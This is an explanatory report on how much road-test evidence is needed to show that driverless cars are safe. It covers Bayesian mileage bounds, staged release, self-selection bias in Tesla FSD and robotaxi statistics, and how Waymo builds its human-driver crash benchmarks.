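|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million | 22 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million | 12.5 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million | 3 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal needs 69 million test miles to reach 95%, a quarter of RAND's mileage. One who starts at 95% needs no test. But the 69 million miles only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would complete them without a death 47% of the time. Most of the final confidence comes from the engineers' work before the test, so the result will not persuade anyone who doubts that work. A sceptic who gives the car a 50% chance of meeting its goal needs RAND's full mileage.

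A single death during testing raises the requirement for an ordinary confidence bound from 275 million miles to about 435 million. For the assessor who started at 90%, it raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is much larger for this assessor because Zhao and colleagues allow the car's fatality rate to be as low as 10^-15 per mile, the lowest they consider possible given that tyres and engines can fail. After a death, the least favourable prior places the assessor's 90% probability at that rate. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the assessor's favourable belief.

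Zhao and colleagues warn that the method's least favourable prior for a confidence bound can be too optimistic for another quantity, such as the expected failure rate. The example also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, relaxed that assumption for software that decides when a car should intervene. As the failure-free run grew longer, the conservative confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because easy conditions can persist and even poor software may then have a very long run without failures.

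### When earlier miles count after an update

Developers of driverless cars update their software during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the software version the claim is about, and that every version needs some road testing. With monthly updates, RAND's 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. If nobody died, the upper bound on each version's death rate would be about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

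To count earlier miles, the assessor has to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is of this. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who started at 90%. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch.

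The last figure calls for a longer test even though the assessor has more evidence than before, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's engineering but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the engineers can make an equally strong case for the new version directly, starting again takes fewer miles.

When driving conditions change, measurements can support the "no worse" belief. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven in a city in winter and would now drive there in summer with the same software. Difficult situations made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They used this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer was no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. They left software updates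 to future work.

Updates are harder to justify this way, because a fix can introduce a new fault and weather records can't show how likely that is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a separate, simpler safety system prevents most accidents and the update doesn't change it, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant. They call this only a first approximation, since new driving software may make different mistakes for the safety system to catch.

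### Staged release

If a test before release cannot be long enough, the remaining evidence has to come from use, as it already does in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. At the start, certifiers need only enough confidence for the first six months of a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

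Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this practice of expanding use in stages into a mathematical method. At each stage, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how likely the system is to complete a limited amount of further use without failing. The developer expands use only as far as that result allows.

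An ordinary upper bound can also set the size of each stage. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 3/n per mile, so the next m miles should cause at most 3m/n deaths on average. To keep that figure to 0.3, the developer can add a tenth of the miles driven so far at each stage. A car that starts with a million miles without a death would need 59 stages to pass 275 million.

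Prior evidence of safety allows the mileage to grow much faster. With 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the developer could double the total mileage at each stage. Even under the least favourable prior, the chance of a death in any stage would be at most about 4%, and eight doublings would take the total from 1 million miles to 256 million. This limit depends on the first million miles. Before any driving, the same confidence leaves up to a 10% chance of a death in the first stage, however short, because there could be a 10% chance that the car is so unsafe that it would cause a death at once.

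Staging mainly limits the harm if the car turns out to be dangerous. Suppose its true rate is one death per million miles, about 90 times the human rate. An unconditional release for 275 million miles would cause about 275 deaths. A staged release that stops at the first death would probably end within a few million miles. The plan depends on developers reporting failures quickly, and on the car staying the same between stages. If the software changes, the developer has to discount the earlier miles before calculating the next bound.

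### Who bears the risk of the test

Staged release exposes the public to risk while the system is still being tested. Passengers may have agreed to this, but pedestrians and other drivers have not, and the people exposed in the early stages face the most uncertainty. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with made-up figures for new airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while 10% have one on one flight in 100. Someone boarding a new type faces a risk of about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. But if the less safe types had an accident on one flight in 10,000 instead, 1,000 safe flights would reduce the risk by less than a tenth.

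A bad type is a real possibility. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly wrong after they entered service.

The usual reply is that people also die while release is delayed. Human drivers were killing about 30,000 people a year in the United States when Kalra wrote a commentary for RAND on the question. She argued that releasing cars slightly less safe than human drivers could save lives overall, if developers used the experience to improve them sooner, but acknowledged that public anger after a crash could stop the industry altogether. A lower total number of deaths does not resolve the objection to being put at risk for other people's benefit. Kalra and Paddock's report proposes pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and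 consumers share the liability, which would at least spread the financial cost.

Littlewood and Strigini think it can be reasonable to accept a weaker safety requirement early in a system's life, but that doing so is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They object to hiding that decision behind technical evidence that cannot support it.

The case for early release also conflicts with the method for expanding it. Early release saves lives only if developers keep improving the car, but the bound at each stage assumes that the car has not changed or that every change leaves it no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a 1% doubt about a single update added 19 million miles to the driving required, or about ten months of driving for RAND's fleet.

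## How does self-selection distort public trials?

The bounds and mileages so far assume that the test is a fair sample of the conditions of use. Public trials rarely meet that assumption. Volunteers decide whether to try a car or chatbot, and then when and where to use it. If those decisions are related to the chance of failure, the trial has self-selection bias.

Suppose that 90% of a car's future driving will be easy, with 1 failure per million miles, and 10% will be hard, with 81. The true failure rate is

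0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9 per million miles.

Volunteers may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or confusing roadworks. If only 1% of their trial miles are hard, the measured rate will converge on

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 81 = 1.8 per million miles,

a fifth of the true rate, however long the trial runs.

A longer trial makes the conclusion worse. After 100,000 miles, the trial would probably have had no failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be 30 per million miles, which is loose but correct. After 10 million miles and 18 failures, the bound would be 2.7 per million miles, less than a third of the true rate.

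### Why more data does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error of any sample, random or not. If the sample contains n cases from a population of N, and f = n/N, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a case's outcome and its inclusion in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it is exact if the recorded outcomes are correct.

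Random sampling typically keeps ρ to about 1/√N in size. The error is then about σ/√n, the usual standard error, and the size of the population hardly matters. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. If it stays fixed, the ratio of the error to the usual standard error grows with √N.

In the driving example, suppose the 10 million trial miles are 1% of the billion miles that the car will eventually drive. If each mile counts as 1 if it has a failure and 0 if not, σ is about 0.003. The trial's error of −7.2 per million then corresponds to a ρ of only −0.00024. A random sample of about 170,000 miles, with one or two failures, would typically be as accurate as the trial.

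Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Vaccination surveys could later be checked directly against the US government's count of people vaccinated. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. According to Harvard (2021), the survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April, meaning that a random sample of fewer than 10 people would typically have been as accurate. A poll of 1,000 people came close to the official figures. The poll's organisers had worked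 to make its sample representative, even giving tablets to people without internet access.

Such errors are common. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared vaccination rates from 34 German surveys with the official rate among people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine of the surveys differed from the official rate by more than sampling error could explain, and 24 of those overestimated it.

Bradley and colleagues could measure the error because they had an official figure to compare against. No official failure rate exists for a car before its release, so testers cannot calculate ρ and instead have to look for selection bias in who drives, where and when.

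### Owners who choose when to switch the system on

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. The owner decides when to use it. Tesla's *Article 39*, safety statistics supporting an application for European approval, compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is, roughly, one severe enough to set off an airbag.

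| Road type | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million manual miles | Major collisions per million FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45.7% | 63.1% | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Arterial | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.459 | 0.144 |
| Urban collector | 33.0% | 22.1% | 0.760 | 0.383 |
| Local access | 11.3% | 4.3% | 0.999 | 0.597 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.200 |

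Across all roads, the FSD rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. But owners use FSD more on highways, where manual drivers also crash less. To remove that difference, an analyst can apply the manual mix of roads to the FSD rates:

0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.262.

The reduction is now 48%, so the choice of road accounted for 13 of the 61 percentage points.

Tesla avoids this error by comparing the rates within each road type. It acknowledges that it cannot yet do the same for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult manoeuvres, and that these may influence when owners switch FSD on. The software's limits can also affect when FSD is in use. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive in conditions that are riskier for any driver.

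Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers than other owners, or live near better roads. Koopman divides the 6.4 billion miles Tesla had reported by about 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and gets roughly 2,200 miles per vehicle, so many owners probably use FSD rarely or never.

The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the 2025 collision rates in the table, that shift alone would raise the overall FSD rate by about 7%. Because the overall rate depends on the mix of roads, it is weak evidence of whether the software is good or has become worse.

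### Comparing Tesla owners with everyone else

Tesla's best-known claims compare FSD with the average American driver. In November 2025 it advertised "7x fewer major collisions". For highways, Koopman cites about 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features and 1.5 million for the US average. FSD's advantage is about sixfold over the average but only 1.8-fold over a manually driven Tesla. Most of the sixfold difference comes from the cars, their owners or the way Tesla counts crashes.

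Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing. The government data have no suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the split from its own manually driven cars. This assumes that moving from a highway to a city street raises the risk by the same proportion for other drivers as for Tesla owners.

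Koopman objects that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. He also objects to how crashes are counted. The national benchmark includes vehicles that were towed without an airbag going off, which Tesla's count leaves out. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The most violent crashes can also destroy the equipment that would report them. Missing crashes of this kind break the condition that Meng's identity needs, because they are recorded as safe miles.

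Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada by early 2026. With that many collisions, the 95% margin of error is only about 7% either way. Nearly all the doubt about the comparison comes from selection and definitions, which another billion miles would not fix.

### Drivers who qualify, and drivers who intervene

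The first ordinary owners to get FSD Beta, an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, were those with high driving scores. Tesla's *Safety Score* uses a driver's habits to predict how many collisions they would have per million miles without FSD. An entry rule based on such a score selects people who would crash less often anyway and who are probably better at supervising the software.

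Teslarati reported Tesla's claim that cars with FSD Beta had 0.31 crashes per million miles in 2022, against 1.53 for the average American, a reduction of 80%. If those drivers would have crashed half as often as average without the software, the right benchmark would be about 0.77, and the reduction would be 60%.

Supervision causes a larger problem for anyone who wants to know how the car would do alone. If supervisors prevent a share c of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause, then

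observed rate = (1 − c) × unsupervised rate.

The observed FSD rate is 0.2 major collisions per million miles. If owners catch 90% of the dangerous errors, the unsupervised rate would be 2 per million, about four times the manual rate in the table. If they catch 99%, it would be 20 per million, about 40 times the manual rate. Collision counts alone cannot distinguish between these cases. Because they measure the software and the driver together, they are useful for deciding whether to use FSD as sold, but not whether to remove the driver.

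### Robotaxis and the choice of place and time

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with human safety monitors on board. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Fortune (2026) gave an estimated distance of 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. At Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, between three and four crashes would be expected over that distance.

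Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, but two biases distort it in opposite directions. Electrek (2026) argued that the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have done worse. But robotaxi reports can include slow-speed bumps that an ordinary driver would never report, and Tesla cites an estimate that 60% of US crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. The comparison therefore shows that the early service had many crashes, but it does not give a reliable ratio between its crash rate and that of human drivers.

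Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it announced "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, zero events in 380,000 miles gives an upper bound of about 7.9 per million miles, or one every 127,000 miles. The true rate could still be well above Tesla's minor-collision benchmark. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers "notable", since Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal data, then nine in August and six in September.

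By October 18 Tesla's driverless fleet had covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities with no injuries and no airbag deployments, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tesla's first driverless safety report. Tesla calculated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having no injury crashes.

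However, the expectation of nine may not suit these miles. The service had only recently extended its hours to run from 6 a.m. to midnight, so a fair human benchmark would exclude driving between midnight and 6 a.m. Motorhead also lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's count of zero, though the two counts may classify some trips differently. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the two injury crashes involving Tesla's new Cybercab happened in high-speed runs with a test driver, while its four crashes in driverless taxi service happened at no more than about 8 km/h.

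The choice of cities affects the measured crash rate, as does the choice of hours. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes differences between cities that would change a company's average rate whenever it moved cars from one to another. According to Electrek, Tesla's only unsupervised robotaxi in March 2026 was confined to a small part of its Austin service area. Starting in easy places is sensible, and the resulting rate can be accurate for those places, but it is biased when applied to a whole country.

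Operators can also take over from the software when driving gets difficult. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote human was driving the Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. When a person takes over at such moments, the miles the software drives are easier than the trip as a whole, even if Tesla reports that the system was engaged during the crash.

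Outside researchers could correct for some of these choices if they knew the circumstances of each crash and each mile. Koopman complains that Tesla redacts more of its federal crash reports than any other company. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) raised the same concern about what the public can learn from redacted records.

### Disengagement reports

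Companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads in California have had to file annual reports of their mileage and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the system fails and hands over control, or when the test driver takes control for safety. Disengagements are common enough to count, and dividing them by mileage gives what looks like a failure rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports for 2020 to 2023, together with crash data, to study technical failures and how they changed over time.

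A disengagement depends on the test driver as much as on the software. Suppose two companies have identical software that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so once every 1,000 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait, and the software recovers from half of its errors without help, so they take over once every 20,000 miles. The second company's disengagement rate is 20 times lower, even though its testing is more dangerous.

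Companies also decide which takeovers were necessary for safety and where to test. A company that drives mostly on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that drives in central San Francisco. Even a falling rate at one company could result from better software, easier routes or test drivers who are slower to take over. To turn disengagements into a crash rate, an analyst would need to know what would have happened without each takeover, which the counts do not show. The measure also cannot be used for cars without a test driver on board.

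### Random assignment

The most direct remedy is to randomize access instead of leaving the choice to participants. A company could make FSD available on randomly chosen days and compare all driving on those days with all driving on the others. Weather, traffic, driver skill and any unmeasured factors would then be similar on average in the two groups.

The analyst has to compare days when the system was available with days when it wasn't, even if the owner left it off on an available day. Comparing only the miles driven with FSD on would reintroduce self-selection, because owners choose when to use it. Comparing by availability makes the measured difference smaller. If owners use FSD for half of their miles on available days, a system that halves the crash rate when it is on lowers the overall rate on those days by only a quarter.

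Such a trial would be large but feasible. With the rates of 0.507 and 0.262 calculated above, the formula for comparing two systems gives about 80 million miles per group if everyone uses FSD whenever they can, and about 370 million if they use it half the time. In 2025, North American owners drove about 190 million miles a month with FSD on. If that was half of their driving, they drove about 380 million miles a month in total, so the trial would take about two months.

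Random assignment removes bias from the comparison among participants, but it does not make them representative of other drivers. The trial would also still measure FSD only under human supervision. A company could not ethically require drivers to use the system in conditions where the company expects a crash.

Testers can also choose the routes themselves. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, and it splits the results by weather and time of day. Its engineers also drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. The upper bound on the collision rate from that distance is 3.8 per million miles, more than seven times the rate of major collisions in manual driving in North America. Professional testing removes the effect of owners' choices, but it yields far fewer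 miles, and the drivers can still intervene.

### Reweighting and matching

When random assignment is impossible, an analyst can divide the sample into groups by conditions and give each group the weight it will have in deployment:

estimated rate = Σ (share of future use in group k) × (failures in group k ÷ miles in group k).

This is the calculation applied to the Tesla table above. It removes the bias if the shares are right, every group appears in the sample, and each group's trial miles resemble its future miles.

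Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the opening example, 10 million trial miles include 100,000 hard miles with about eight failures. Reweighting recovers the true rate of 9 per million on average, but with a standard error of about 2.9, because most of the estimate depends on those eight failures. A random sample of 1.1 million miles would be as precise.

The weakest assumption is that, within each group, people who take part resemble those who don't. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India in 2021. One had a median of 25,000 responses and used weights to correct its sample, yet it overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points. The other, about a tenth of the size, was off by 14 points. Weighting by age or region cannot help much if, within each age group and region, vaccinated people are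 more likely to answer.

Matching makes a finer comparison by pairing each FSD trip with a manual trip on the same road, at a similar hour and in similar weather, ideally by the same owner. Studies of Waymo's driverless taxis use a related idea when they adjust the human benchmark for location. Matching assumes that the chosen variables capture everything that affects both the use of the system and the chance of a crash. For example, two trips at the same hour on a clear day would match even if the owner had turned FSD off on one of them because of glare. The analyst also drops trips that have no match, so the result applies only to driving that people do both with FSD and manually.

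### Allowing for selection that nobody measured

An analyst can also calculate how much remaining selection it would take to change the conclusion. Suppose that, on the same type of road, the same driver would crash at most Γ times as often per mile on the manual miles as on the FSD miles. After reweighting, the FSD crash rate in the Tesla table was 0.52 times the manual rate, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.52 × Γ. If Γ is 1.5, the rate with supervised FSD would still be at least 22% lower. If Γ is 1.93 or more, selection could explain the whole advantage.

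To judge the second figure, suppose some conditions are five times as dangerous as the rest and make up 30% of manual miles. Selection would then explain FSD's whole advantage if those conditions made up only about 3% of FSD miles. Weather alone seems unlikely to produce selection that strong, but differences between owners and missing crash records could add to the bias. The analyst cannot estimate Γ from the data, and so has to state a value and defend it.

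None of these remedies works for conditions that the sample lacks entirely. If the volunteers in the opening example never drove in hard conditions, the failure rate there would be zero failures divided by zero miles, and no weighting could fix that. Assuming that hard miles are at most 10 times as dangerous as easy ones gives an upper limit of 1.9 failures per million miles for the overall rate, while assuming at most 100 times gives 10.9. Both assumptions would fit the trial equally well, even after a billion easy miles. Driving 100,000 miles in hard conditions would produce about eight failures, enough to rule out the first assumption.

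## What have driverless miles on public roads shown?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest record of fully driverless travel. This record avoids the main selection problem in Tesla's figures because no owner chooses when to switch the software on and no one behind the wheel prevents crashes. Waymo still chooses the cities and streets where its cars drive, and its staff sometimes advise cars remotely in unusual situations.

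### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact hub that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any reported injury, than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo (2026) announced these figures on 24 September, and they were still its latest in late November.

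The headline figures are percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided, and the crash counts can be calculated from them. If a 94.8% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had 55/0.948, or about 58, and Waymo had 3. The same calculation gives 1,024 expected crashes with any injury and 183 actual ones. The serious-crash counts in the table below are also calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

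| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes that occurred | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
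| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give an exact Poisson 95% interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles. If the benchmark of 0.21 is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the much larger count narrows the range to between 79% and 85%.

The count of three serious crashes has not changed for some time. Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had through December 2025, a 92% reduction, and 47 fewer through March 2026, a 94% reduction. Both figures also imply that Waymo had about three. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove another 100 million miles and apparently had no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20. This could be luck, because at its earlier rate Waymo would have expected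 about 1.8 over that distance, with a 17% chance of none.

Late police reports could also explain it. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026, in which an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. This crash does not seem to be in the total, because the one serious crash in the Phoenix row is probably a fatal crash in nearby Tempe. Such additions would not change the conclusion much, since the reduction would still be about 90% if the true count were six.

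### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The human benchmark starts with police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the human crash rate would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

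Many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. The correction overstates the reduction if people in these cities report a larger share of injury crashes than the national average, and the reverse if they report a smaller share.

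The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for underreporting. If some of those human crashes also go unreported, the benchmarks are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears. The airbag figure is a useful check because it does not depend on the 32% estimate. It shows the same 82% reduction, with about 80 crashes where 437 were expected.

Waymo (2025) made two changes to the comparison that January. Its staff began reading crash reports for injuries of unknown severity and adding them to the injury count, which raises Waymo's own rate. It also began reweighting the human benchmark so that each small part of a metropolitan area counts in proportion to the miles Waymo drives there.

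Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile, so the adjustment raises the benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives mostly in city centres. This is fairer than using a whole county's average. The benchmark can still be too high if Waymo's cars use the easier streets within each small area, or too low if they use the harder ones.

Waymo also leaves freeways out of the benchmark. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the benchmark and make a fleet that avoids them look worse. But any freeway miles in Waymo's own total would make the fleet look better than it should, though Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited.

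The human crash-rate benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low for a taxi fleet that drives more at night than other motorists do.

Finally, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. That makes it suitable for estimating what happens if Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, but not for judging whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Old cars seem to explain little of the difference. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered about 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for recent models only.

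The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out rules for such comparisons and is on its way to becoming an international standard. It calls for matching crash definitions, roads and locations as closely as the data allow. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50% if the starting point is 250,000, but by only 25% if it is 750,000. The checklist's lead author also led the work on Waymo's benchmarks, so meeting its requirements is not an independent endorsement of those benchmarks.

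### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. During that period companies had to report almost any contact, including incidents that few human drivers would report to the police, such as one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

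The researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless count instead of adding unreported ones to the human count. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that 80 would have been reported and another 79 might have been.

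Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure even though the institute did not correct for unreported crashes.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were sure a person would report, the reduction would have been 88%. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting the doubtful cases probably made the published result conservative. Even for the 25 crashes they were sure about, only 68% of the federal reports mentioned any police involvement.

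The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 expected from its benchmark.

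The choice of benchmark greatly affects Waymo's result in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in the wider urban area, while Waymo's adjusted benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably arises because the city's streets are busier than those of the whole urban area. If Waymo had used the 1.27 figure with only the correction for unreported crashes, its 90% reduction in San Francisco would fall to about 64%.

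The institute's study relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash accounts that Waymo wrote, though not on Waymo's benchmark. It would also be hard to repeat, because the researchers had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 distinct incidents before they could classify them. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the present system cannot continuously monitor a large expansion.

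### What kinds of crashes remain

Most companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* measures the share of each company's crashes that falls into each crash type. It compares 828 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes by human drivers.

The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was between about a fifth and a little over half of the human share, depending on which crashes the study counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by definition, because the sample includes both cars.

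These comparisons cannot show that a fleet is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. They also mostly reflect Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' written accounts, and its crash types matched the coded federal data 74% of the time. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact data show that the automated car hit the other vehicle, so the study used the contact data for its rear-end results.

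Waymo's mileage-based figures show a similar pattern. Through June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with a predicted 72. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found the same reduction at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the benchmark. They now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, probably because a car has less control over being hit from behind.

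Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study involved a car with nobody in it. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* attributes about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes to empty vehicles. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving, and the benefit would shrink if the cars carried passengers for more of their miles. The airbag results are less affected, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

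### Deaths

At least two fatal crashes through June 2026 involved a driverless Waymo, the first in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Arash Law's *One Person, Dog Killed In Speeding-Related Multi-Vehicle Collision Involving Waymo Robotaxi* (2025), police found that a vehicle had hit six others at an intersection, and one person died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

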